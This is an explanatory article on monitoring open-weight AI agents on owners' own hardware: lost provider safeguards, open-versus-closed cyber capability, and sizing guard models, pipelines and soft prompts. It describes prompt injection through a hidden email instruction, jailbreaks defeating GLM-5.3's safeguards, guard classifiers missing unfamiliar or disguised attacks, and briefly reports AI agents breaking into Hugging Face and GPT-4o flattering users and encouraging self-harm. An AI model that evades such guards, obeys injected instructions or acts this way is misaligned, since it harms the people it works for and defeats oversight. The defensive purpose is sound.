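# Safety monitoring for open-weight AI agents run on users' own hardware

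## What is lost when an agent runs on its owner's machine

Safety monitoring means watching what an AI agent reads, writes and does closely enough to catch its mistakes and other people's misuse of it. For most commercial AI, the company that hosts the model does much of this work. But an agent can also run entirely on its owner's machine, using a model that anyone may download. In that case, no company screens the requests or keeps the logs, and none can switch the agent off.

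An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and a computer with enough memory to load it can use the model without dealing with its developer again. Owners of ordinary computers usually run a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and so needs less memory. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send them requests over the internet.

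A model by itself only produces output from input. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a shell (the command line through which one program runs others), and lets it take several steps towards a goal. The software around the model, called the agent program, sends the model its instructions, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it, and feeds the result back for the next step. The model and the agent program often come from different makers. When the Chinese company Z.ai tested its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it ran the model inside Claude Code, an agent program from its competitor Anthropic, according to *GLM-5.3*, an account of the release by the Italian firm noze.

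The owner is the person or organisation with administrative control of the machine. Most of the difficulty in monitoring an agent arises because the owner can install, alter or delete any software on the machine, including the monitoring software.

### Why people run models themselves

People usually run agents on their own machines for privacy. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes a software consultancy that runs two open-weight models on a workstation with two graphics cards, reachable only over its private network. A coding agent on a cloud service may send a client's code to the provider, and some of the consultancy's clients rule out third-party cloud AI. Hospitals and law firms have stronger privacy concerns. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites researchers who used local models to anonymise radiology reports, and points out that a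 client could lose legal privilege in court if a provider logs their lawyer's prompts.

Cost also matters, though the savings vary. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026), the founder of a small software company, wrote that a workstation card had paid for itself within two or three months. But McNulty and Copeland warned that the hardware and the hours of configuring, benchmarking and maintenance make running agents locally wrong for many firms.

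Running a downloaded model also makes a business less dependent on a provider. A provider can raise its prices, restrict access or retire a model that the business relies on, whereas a downloaded file keeps working as it did on the first day, even without an internet connection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

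These motives affect which monitoring tools owners will accept. A business that chose a local model to keep outsiders from reading its files will not welcome a safety tool that sends those files to an outsider, even if the tool works well.

### One request, hosted and local

Suppose someone asks an agent to find the unpaid invoices in a mailbox and email a reminder to each customer. If the model is hosted, the provider can see the whole job, even when the agent program runs on the user's laptop, because every email the agent reads and every message it drafts passes through the provider's servers.

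The provider knows which account sent the request and may have checked the customer's identity. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, screens the input. The main model, which its developer has trained to decline harmful tasks, then answers, and another filter checks the answer before it reaches the agent program. The provider logs the exchange under the customer's account. Staff and automated systems search these logs for patterns that no single request would reveal, and can ban the account if they find misuse. If someone discovers a weakness months later, the provider can patch the model for every customer at once or withdraw it.

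*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why most of these provider-side safeguards fail once the weights are public. Here is what happens to each safeguard when the same request goes to a model on the owner's machine.

| Step | Hosted service | Owner's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | Provider can verify who is asking | Disappears: the model runs for anyone with a copy |
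| Input screening | Classifier examines each request | Disappears unless the owner installs a substitute |
| The model's trained refusals | Active | Remain in the weights, but the owner can remove them |
| Output screening | Filter examines each answer | Disappears unless the owner installs a substitute |
| Account log | Provider keeps it | Disappears: only the owner's own records exist, if any |
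| Search for misuse across accounts | Provider compares many customers | Disappears: no one holds the records of many machines |
| Ban | Provider closes the account | Disappears: there is no account |
| Update or withdrawal | One change reaches every user | Developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |

The last row is easy to underrate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. A developer who finds a fault in such a model can publish a corrected version but cannot make people download it.

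Developers can ship a model with bundled safeguards, which are protections built into the weights or supplied as separate software. The separate software works only while the owner leaves it running. Z.ai, for instance, announced that GLM-5.3 came with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Critics cited in a news report by Baptista and Chen said such safeguards become harder to enforce after others have downloaded and altered the model.

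Even the training may give little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which sells the hosted alternative and so has an interest in the comparison. However, government testers got similar results with other open models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw no case in which the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stopped it from attempting offensive hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

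Hosting a model does not always restore all of the provider's oversight. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, recommended a commercial service that runs open-weight models inside protected hardware so that the operator cannot read the conversations. The operator therefore cannot check them for misuse, though it can still close an account for non-payment.

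### Three kinds of owner

How much the missing steps matter depends on what the owner wants, and three cases cover most of the ground.

An agent can go wrong even when its owner is careful. Ellis's local model had been valuable to his business, but he would not trust it unsupervised because it got stuck in endless loops and invented facts, especially after it was quantised to fit a consumer graphics card. Lee warned readers that an agent with access to their files could easily delete things, share private data or leave the computer less secure. Larger models also make mistakes. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

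Someone else may also hijack the same owner's agent, usually through prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads divert it from its task. One of the emails in the invoice example might contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. A hosting company might recognise that instruction from attacks on its other customers. On a private machine, only the owner is in a position to notice it, and the owner handed over the job to avoid having to watch it. But this owner wants to know about such attacks and will install whatever helps detect them.

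In the second case, the owner must supervise somebody else. The owner may be an employer, a parent, or a deployer, meaning an organisation that puts an agent to work for its staff or customers. The user may want something from the agent that the owner does not. McNulty and Copeland gave the example of a firm that runs agents with unrestricted permissions only in isolated virtual machines, which are simulated computers walled off from the real one, with no access to client code, client data or live systems. The supervising owner can notice trouble if the machine keeps records that the user cannot alter. A customer or colleague who receives the agent's work might also notice it. This supervision depends on who has the administrator's password. A teenager who has it, or an employee who downloads the same model at home, is now an owner and no longer a supervised user.

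Finally, some owners intend harm. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe forecast that each member of a criminal group might manage a team of private agents that break into a network and spread across it with only occasional attention. The use of open-weight models for some other crimes is already documented. Casper and colleagues noted that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. It is hard to say how much people misuse local language models because, as Sokhansanj observed, such misuse leaves little for researchers to trace.

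Nobody at such an owner's machine is both able and willing to raise an alarm, and any guard or log there runs only if the owner allows it. Others who might notice a problem include the victim, the operators of the networks and services the agent connects to, the model hub that supplied the weights, and perhaps a company that rented out the hardware.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A missing safeguard matters more when the model is more capable. The most careful public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones covers hacking, and comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI matched two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that had performed about as well, and measured the gap as the difference between their release dates.

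Part of the evidence came from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

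AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. The one it reported in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it was released.

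AISI therefore put the gap between closed and open models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before open models with similar abilities, but without the same safeguards, become available.

The figure has several limits, most of which AISI stated itself. The upper end is based on a small number of simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a run stalled, it was unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking skills. The comparison also excludes two closed models from April 2026,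 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. In July, it was not yet known whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

Later results are mixed. Kimi K3, whose weights followed within weeks, reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one run out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI reported that on a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading closed models did so on 20 on average. GLM-5.3 then went further, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, the firm's best result for an openly available model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an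 October 2026 analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier.

Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in general ability, rather than hacking, between January and May 2026. Its index combines tests differently from AISI's, so the two figures do not form a series. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that the drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 months means the gap is closing steadily.

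Lower prices also narrow the gap, which comparing dates does not show, because an attacker with a cheaper, weaker model can afford many more attempts. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised rates, a full-length run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Which models run on which hardware

The models in those tests are not the ones that run on a laptop. A rough rule gives the memory that a model's weights need:

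memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantising them to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to a quarter. The table applies these figures to current open-weight models. The agent's context, the text it is working with, takes additional memory.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Typical machine |
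|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 14 GB | Well-equipped laptop, or one 24 GB graphics card |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 148 GB | 37 GB | One 24 GB card, with further compression or help from system memory |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 643 GB | 161 GB | Workstation with several large cards |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 1,496 GB | 374 GB | Data-centre server |
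| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,507 GB | 377 GB | Data-centre server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Data-centre servers |

A common type of data-centre server has eight 80 GB GPUs, for a total of 640 GB of memory. GLM-5.3 fits in that memory at 4 bits per weight, but Kimi K3 is too large, going by the size TechInformed reported when Moonshot released the weights.

Qwen 3.8 27B, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2026, is arguably the best model that an ordinary enthusiast can now run. In Alibaba's benchmark results, it beats Qwen 3.7-Plus, a closed model that was still among the company's strongest of any size in May. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran it on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The file took up 17 GB, somewhat more than the rule predicts, because the format keeps some parameters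 at higher precision. Working offline, the model built him a usable tool for labelling photographs. At its default setting, it spent 21 minutes on a drawing that took a little over two minutes with its reasoning switched off. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, 24 GB on a graphics card is enough for the 4-bit version, 48 GB removes most of the compromises, and the full 16-bit version requires 72 GB.

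Compressing a model further can make it less accurate. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of the same Qwen model cut down to 7.2 GB. This version ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit copy but got 12 of 47 items right on a test of sorting requests, compared with 19 for the 4-bit copy. This is one hobbyist's test, and all the losses fell on a single field of the answer. But it agrees with Ellis's complaint, and it means that an owner may not get the ability and reliability a developer measured at full precision.

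To run the strongest models, an owner has to buy or rent powerful equipment. Sokhansanj argued that this makes them easier to oversee than a model on a laptop, since a data centre needs investment and a physical presence. The distinction is not firm, because many large models use a mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters take part in producing each token. Software can therefore keep the most used parts on the graphics card and leave the rest in cheaper system memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reported in December that a group called Axel Labs had run the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in this way on one gaming card. The computer still needed several hundred gigabytes of memory, which is far more than a household machine has, but a small company, legitimate or criminal, could easily afford it.

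Smaller models are also catching up. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best model that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that small models are more often tuned to particular benchmarks and may lag further in practice. Most people choose the smaller model when there is one. noze found that by 2 September 2026, a week after release, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads and the full GLM-5.3 had 94,403, and volunteers had already published quantised copies of both.

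An owner who runs an agent on their own machine has little memory to spare. In *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, Bartlett (2026) loaded NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt onto a 24 GB card that sells second-hand for about $1,580. The model generated about 90 tokens a second, which is ample for an agent. With memory reserved for a 128,000-token context, about 2.3 GB of the card was left free. Any second model meant to monitor the first would have to fit into that space or run somewhere else.

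## Fitting a guard model into the memory and time available

Adding a guard model to a local agent takes memory, because the machine has to hold two models at once, and time, because the agent must wait for each verdict. The owner can estimate both before downloading anything. Many guards that work well in a data centre need too much memory or run too slowly on the owner's machine.

### How much memory is left for a guard

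The sizing rule from the previous section also applies to guards. On a 24 GB graphics card, a 30-billion-parameter agent at 4 bits takes about 15 GB. An 8-billion-parameter guard at 4 bits takes another 4 GB, and a 1-billion-parameter guard takes about 0.5 GB. That leaves 5 GB free with the larger guard, or 8.5 GB with the smaller one.

The agent's context takes up most of the remaining memory. For every token it has read, a model stores a set of numbers in each of its layers so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token.

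context memory = tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

An agent with 48 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer needs about 0.2 MB of memory for each token. A 32,000-token context then takes about 6.3 GB, which fits beside the 1-billion-parameter guard but not beside the 8-billion-parameter one. The guard also needs memory for its own context, about 0.5 GB to read 4,000 tokens if it has 32 layers and stores as many numbers in each. Designs differ a lot, so an owner should take the layer count and the numbers stored per layer from each model's published configuration.

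Model files can be larger than the rule predicts. In *Nexus*, Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026) describe software that picks a model to suit a phone or computer. One of their models, with 360 million parameters, took up 724 MB at 16 bits, almost exactly as predicted. Another, with 1.7 billion parameters at 3 bits, took up 860 MB, but the rule predicts 640 MB.

A model needs more memory when running than its weights take up. On a phone with 8 GB of memory, a 2.6-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needed about 2.5 GB including its context, nearly twice the size of the weights alone. The phone had 2.7 to 2.9 GB free with other apps open, but the software keeps 450 MB in reserve for the system, so it did not load the model. Shekar and colleagues had reason to be careful, since running a 7-billion-parameter model on another 8 GB phone had damaged that phone beyond repair. Computers need a reserve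 too. *MemVanta* (2026), a study of running quantised models on ordinary processors, points out that a program whose peak memory use is close to the machine's total may fail in use even if it passed a benchmark when run alone.

The card in Bartlett's test had 2.3 GB free beside a 74-billion-parameter agent, which is enough for a 1-billion-parameter guard but not an 8-billion one. The owner can also keep the guard in main memory and run it on the processor, but this is usually much slower.

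### How long the agent waits

The total delay is the number of checked actions times the time per check. If an agent takes 200 actions and each check takes 1.5 seconds, the guard adds five minutes to the job. At 0.05 seconds per check, it adds ten seconds. Five minutes may not matter on an overnight job, but it may lead someone waiting at the keyboard to switch the guard off.

The time per check depends heavily on how much text the guard has to read. On the phone that Shekar and colleagues tested, a model with 0.8 billion parameters read 60 to 74 tokens a second, so it took about 18 seconds to start answering a 1,200-token prompt. At that speed, a guard that read 1,200 tokens before each of 200 actions would add about an hour to the job. The phone also slowed as it heated up. With identical settings and prompts, it generated 26 tokens a second at the start of a test session and 15 in a repeat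 run midway through, so a guard's speed on a cool phone is a poor guide to its speed during a long job.

A guard can save time by reusing its earlier work instead of rereading everything at each step. The guard in *MobileGrail* (2026), which monitors phone agents' actions, does this. The other savings come from making the guard smaller or running it less often.

### Shrinking a large guard

Meta's Llama Guard models are a common starting point. These language models read a list of hazards together with the text to check, and reply "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories that apply. Llama Guard 3 comes in 8-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions. In 2024 Meta's researchers compressed the smaller one into Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 by pruning it (removing the parts of the network that contribute least) and storing its parameters at 4 bits. By the sizing rule, it needs at most about half a gigabyte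 of memory. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a guard that runs in real time on a phone's processor.

A smaller guard makes more mistakes, and it does worse on some kinds of content than others. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) tested both sizes of Llama Guard 3 on the same 600 harmless prompts, many of which superficially resembled harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 4.8% of them, and the 1-billion-parameter version 11.5%. The smaller version also largely failed to flag self-harm and private information, two categories with few examples in the public data.

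The same team then tried distillation, in which a large model labels a body of text and a small one learns to reproduce the labels. Llama Guard 3 8B took about eight hours on an 8 GB graphics card to sort roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets into seven hazard categories or none. The researchers trained six small classifiers on these labels and tested them on 6,361 prompts that Llama Guard had not labelled, most of them from datasets kept out of training. The table compares the two most useful classifiers with their teacher. The delays are for a six-core desktop processor without a graphics card.

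| Guard | Parameters | Delay per check | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | Not measured | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Small language model (Qwen2.5) | 0.5 billion | 128 ms at 8 bits | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| Text classifier (DistilBERT) | 66 million | 24 ms | 77.1% | 10.3% |

DistilBERT reads the whole text in one pass and scores each category, whereas the Qwen model generates its verdict as text, which takes longer. DistilBERT needs about 0.26 GB even at 32 bits per parameter and would add about five seconds to a job with 200 checks. It blocked slightly more harmful prompts than its teacher model but flagged twice as many harmless ones. An even smaller classifier, with 22 million parameters, took 8 ms but flagged a fifth of the harmless prompts.

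A distilled guard repeats its teacher's errors and adds some of its own. About two-thirds of the training prompts were safe and only around 1,300 concerned self-harm, so a classifier could score well while ignoring that category. Cruz Filho and colleagues countered this by giving rare categories more weight. When they removed the weighting from the lightest classifier, its F1 score on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right.) Compressing the Qwen classifier to 8 bits also lowered its average F1 across categories, from 0.50 to 0.47. The table lists the speed of this compressed version but the accuracy of the uncompressed one.

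But a larger guard would not have fixed the poor detection of harmful medical, legal or financial advice. Every model in the study, including the 8-billion-parameter teacher, caught only about 14% of it on the full test. The researchers blame the category's definition, which overlaps with both ordinary advice and instructions for crime.

The study's training and test prompts were all in English, so it doesn't show whether these guards work in other languages. Llama Guard processed at most 512 tokens of each prompt when labelling, and the Qwen classifier trained on at most 128, or roughly a hundred words. Many web pages and email threads that agents read are far longer. An owner could split a 1,200-token page into ten pieces and check each, but at 128 ms per piece this would take about 1.3 seconds, and a harmful instruction spread over two pieces might look harmless in each.

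*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar small classifier for phones that reads only the user's request and decides whether the main model should answer it. Each check took 100 to 160 ms on three phones, the oldest a Samsung S21, so 200 checks would add about 27 seconds. In tests with seven small language models, the classifier cut unsafe answers by at least 87% on average, but the tests used 170 harmful requests and no harmless ones. It wrongly flagged only 2.9% of acceptable requests in the team's own dataset, but its training examples came from the same dataset.

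Nakka and colleagues kept the guard separate from the main model because quantising a model can weaken its trained refusals. Three of the seven models gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of direct harmful requests. Someone can also publish a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once a user compresses it. A separate guard does not inherit these faults from the main model.

### Doing without a graphics card

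The guards that need the least memory and time do not use a language model. Majhi and colleagues tested classifiers that count words and short strings of letters, giving more weight to those that are rare across the training data. A simple statistical model then turns the counts into a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (an attack). The two main models they compared were a support vector machine, which adds up the weighted counts and needs about 80 MB of memory, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and needs about 120 MB.

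The task was to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. The researchers collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them malicious, and set aside a random sample for testing. LightGBM caught 96% of the attacks in that sample and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless prompts. A 2-billion-parameter language model trained on the same data caught 97%, with about as many false alarms. The support vector machine did nearly as well and took 3.4 ms per check, though on a 32-core server much more powerful than a laptop. The researchers concluded from results like these that most traffic does not need a guard model that runs on a graphics card.

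The conclusion depends on future attacks resembling past ones. When the researchers trained the classifiers on four of the sources and tested them on the other five, LightGBM caught 26% of the attacks and the support vector machine 27%. Words that do not appear in the training data carry almost no weight, so an attack in unfamiliar wording looks like ordinary text. LightGBM scored 72% of the new attacks as clearly harmless rather than doubtful enough to deserve a second look.

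Disguised text is a further problem. The researchers misspelt words, replaced letters with digits and inserted invisible characters. In the main results, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.95 on this text, against 0.69 for the language model. However, the paper's appendices give LightGBM an F1 of only 0.35 on the disguised test prompts. The classifier behind the higher figure may have seen disguised examples in training, which could explain the difference. Until someone settles the question, an owner should not rely on the higher figure.

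Mamba-130M, a small neural network, did best on unfamiliar attacks, catching 97.5% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test. Each check took 24 ms on a data-centre graphics card and 1.7 seconds on a CPU, where 200 checks would take more than five and a half minutes. In this study, then, catching new jailbreaks quickly did require a graphics card.

The distilled DistilBERT classifier provides stronger support for running guards on a processor. It takes account of how words fit together, runs in 24 ms on a desktop and still performed well on harmful prompts from sources outside its training data. But Cruz Filho and colleagues left jailbreaks and prompt injection out of its task, so its results do not show whether it would avoid the failure that Majhi's team found. DeBERTa, a comparable classifier that was trained on jailbreaks, caught only 48% of unfamiliar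 jailbreaks. An owner whose main worry is plainly harmful content can run the guard without a graphics card. None of these studies has found a guard that is both fast on a processor and reliable against new ways of hijacking an agent.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger guard

In a staged pipeline, a small, fast guard scores everything, and only uncertain cases go to a larger, slower one. The aim is to get most of the large guard's accuracy with little more compute than the small one needs.

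average delay = fast check + share passed on × slow check

If a fast guard takes 0.05 seconds to check each action and passes a tenth of them to a slow guard that takes 1.5 seconds, the average is 0.2 seconds per action. Over 200 actions that is 40 seconds, compared with five minutes if the slow guard checks everything.

Majhi and colleagues built such a pipeline, called GuardChain. It decides the obvious cases with a list of text patterns, scores the rest with LightGBM, and sends any prompt scoring between 0.35 and 0.65 to Mamba-130M. On familiar attacks, only 1.9% of prompts reached the last stage, and the average check took 33 ms, compared with 49 ms for LightGBM alone. But F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.91, because the pattern list decided 18% of the prompts before they reached a better classifier and got too many of them wrong. A crude first stage should therefore pass prompts on rather than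 make final decisions about them, unless the owner has tested its rules carefully.

The pipeline failed on unfamiliar attacks because, as noted above, LightGBM's wrong scores fell outside the doubtful band. The pipeline sent 20% of the prompts to the slow guard and caught 40% of the attacks, while Mamba-130M on its own caught nearly all of them. Widening the doubtful band improves detection but adds delay. On disguised text, with the support vector machine as the fast guard, a much wider band raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82 but sent 55% of the prompts to the slow guard instead of 6%. In the worked example above, sending 55% would bring the delay to almost three minutes.

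*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) instead uses a separate stage for each step in handling a request. The system screens the request, classifies it, looks up supporting documents and checks the answer. It is built around a 4-billion-parameter model that an owner could run at home. In a test on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the system blocked 88% of the harmful prompts and 10.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 69% and 1.5% for the model's own refusals.

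SAFESHIELD averaged 297 ms per request on a set of 400 harmful prompts because its first check rejected most of them. A harmless question about the capital of France went through the whole pipeline and took 917 ms. With the first check removed, the average on the harmful set rose to four seconds because more requests reached the answer checks, which include generating several versions of an answer to see whether they agree. Most of an honest owner's requests are harmless and will go through the whole pipeline, so the 297 ms average understates how long that owner will wait.

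Zhou and colleagues also tested a version in which the first check records its verdict but does not stop the request. The share of harmful requests the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54%, although the check was no less accurate. This suggests that hiding the delay by letting the agent continue during the check is risky, because a deletion or payment may go through before the guard returns the right verdict.

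### Replacing the second model with soft prompts

Another way to save memory is to make the main model behave as if a guard model were monitoring it. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) does this with a soft prompt, a sequence of learned vectors that the software places in front of every request, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vectors have the same form as the model's internal representations of words but need not correspond to real words.

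Training starts with a main model that answers a request and a guard that estimates the probability that the answer is safe. The pair returns the answer with that probability, and otherwise returns a standard refusal. The researchers adjusted 100 vectors until the main model, without the guard, gave each response about as often as the pair would. They measured the difference with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If that distance is D, the average of any rating between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2D between the two systems. A distance of 0.05 allows a difference of at most 0.1 in an average safety rating. The guarantee applies only to the kind of requests on which the distance is known to be small, and it covers only agreement with the guarded pair, whose guard may be wrong.

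Adding a 1-billion-parameter guard model to a 3-billion-parameter model raised the computation per token by 39%, compared with 9% for the soft prompt, which increased memory use by less than 1%. On a well-known jailbreak, the soft prompt raised the share of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers rated safe from 37% to 77%.

The soft prompt made the model somewhat less useful, however. On a phone, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, and the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 58% to 54%. It refused 36% of 2,000 safe requests, compared with 27% without the soft prompt, though the pair of models refused just as many. A variant trained with a different measure of the difference between the systems refused 85% of the safe requests.

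For an agent, the main drawback of a soft prompt is that the protection is not independent of the model it protects. A soft prompt gives no separate verdict that the agent program could log or act on, and an instruction that hijacks the model may also override the trained caution. Soft prompts are better suited to a phone that has no room for a second model than to a machine that does. An owner who does not want the protection can leave the vectors out.

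### Why published scores are hard to compare

A guard model can only detect the hazards on its list. In the jailbreak tests by Majhi and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 1B scored zero because its 14 categories cover harmful content such as violence and hate, and a prompt that tells a model to ignore its instructions and play a role contains none of these. Cruz Filho and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with guards from Google and IBM because those guards' categories do not match the seven used by their classifiers. Any difference in score might have come from how they mapped one list to the other.

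The mix of test prompts can also make an F1 score misleading, so the score means little without the false alarm rate. In the test on unfamiliar jailbreaks, 97% of the prompts were attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.984, but it flagged all 100 harmless prompts.

Safety ratings also vary with the guard used. Alfarra and colleagues used one guard to rate a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to a standard set of harmful prompts, and it rated 71% of them safe. A guard from IBM rated 92% safe for the same model and prompts. This 21-point difference was as large as many of the improvements researchers report for their methods.

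### Choosing a guard for a phone, a laptop or a workstation

The owner first subtracts the agent's weights, its context and a reserve for the system from the memory available. The guard must fit in what is left. The owner then multiplies the time per check by the number of checks in a typical job to get the total checking time. Among the guards that fit both the memory and the time available, the best choice is the one that covers the hazards the owner is worried about and does best on a sample of the owner's own work. If there are two guards, the slower one should check every action that would be hard to undo, even if the faster one rates it harmless, because the fast guards' worst errors are not marked by low confidence.

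On a phone with 8 GB of memory, the agent and guard share less than about 2.5 GB. A small classifier like LiteLMGuard is the sensible default, since a language model that reads a long context before every action is too slow. A soft prompt uses almost no extra memory or time and can be added if the model's supplier provides one. The phone should ask its user before any action that cannot be reversed, because no guard that fits has been shown to be reliable enough to decide alone.

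On a laptop, a classifier the size of DistilBERT can check every action on the CPU, leaving the graphics memory to the agent. If there is half a gigabyte left for weights, plus some for context, a 1-billion-parameter guard can also check the actions that are hard to undo. If the larger guard checks 20 out of 200 actions at 1.5 seconds each, the two guards together add about 35 seconds. If prompt injection is the main concern, at least one of them needs to have been trained on it.

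A workstation with a second graphics card, or one card with 48 GB, can keep an 8-billion-parameter guard loaded and check every action with it. Majhi's team measured 418 ms per check for a guard of about this size on a data-centre card, or 84 seconds over 200 actions. On a single 24 GB card with a 30-billion-parameter agent, the owner has to choose between the larger guard and a long context. A 1-billion-parameter guard is usually the better compromise because it leaves more memory for context, and an agent that loses track of its task creates its own risks. Even the 8-billion-parameter guard let through about a quarter of the harmful prompts in the distillation study, so using the extra memory for a larger guard is more certain to reduce false alarms than to improve safety.

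## Choosing what the guard examines and when it raises an alarm

A guard can judge only what the agent program passes to it. On a machine the owner controls, the guard can read any of four things: the conversation (the owner's requests and the agent's replies), each proposed action before it runs, the reasoning the model writes before acting, and the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its next word.

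| What the guard reads | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Harmful requests, familiar attack wording, requests outside the agent's job | Harmful actions that follow a harmless request | One or two checks per request |
| Proposed action | Wrong recipients, deletions and payments the owner did not authorise | Harm spread over several innocent-looking actions, and steps the agent should have taken but did not | A check at every step, and a record of earlier steps |
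| Written reasoning | Purposes that the action alone does not show | Anything the model does not write down | More text to read at every step |
| Activations | Signals present before the model writes anything | Whatever the training examples left out | Little delay, but new training for each model |

### Why judging single messages fails

Suppose the agent that chases unpaid invoices proposes to email a customer list to an outside address. This is legitimate if the owner gave the agent that address at the start, but it is theft if the address came from an instruction hidden in an email the agent opened forty steps earlier. The message is the same in both cases, so even a very large guard model cannot tell them apart if it reads only the message.

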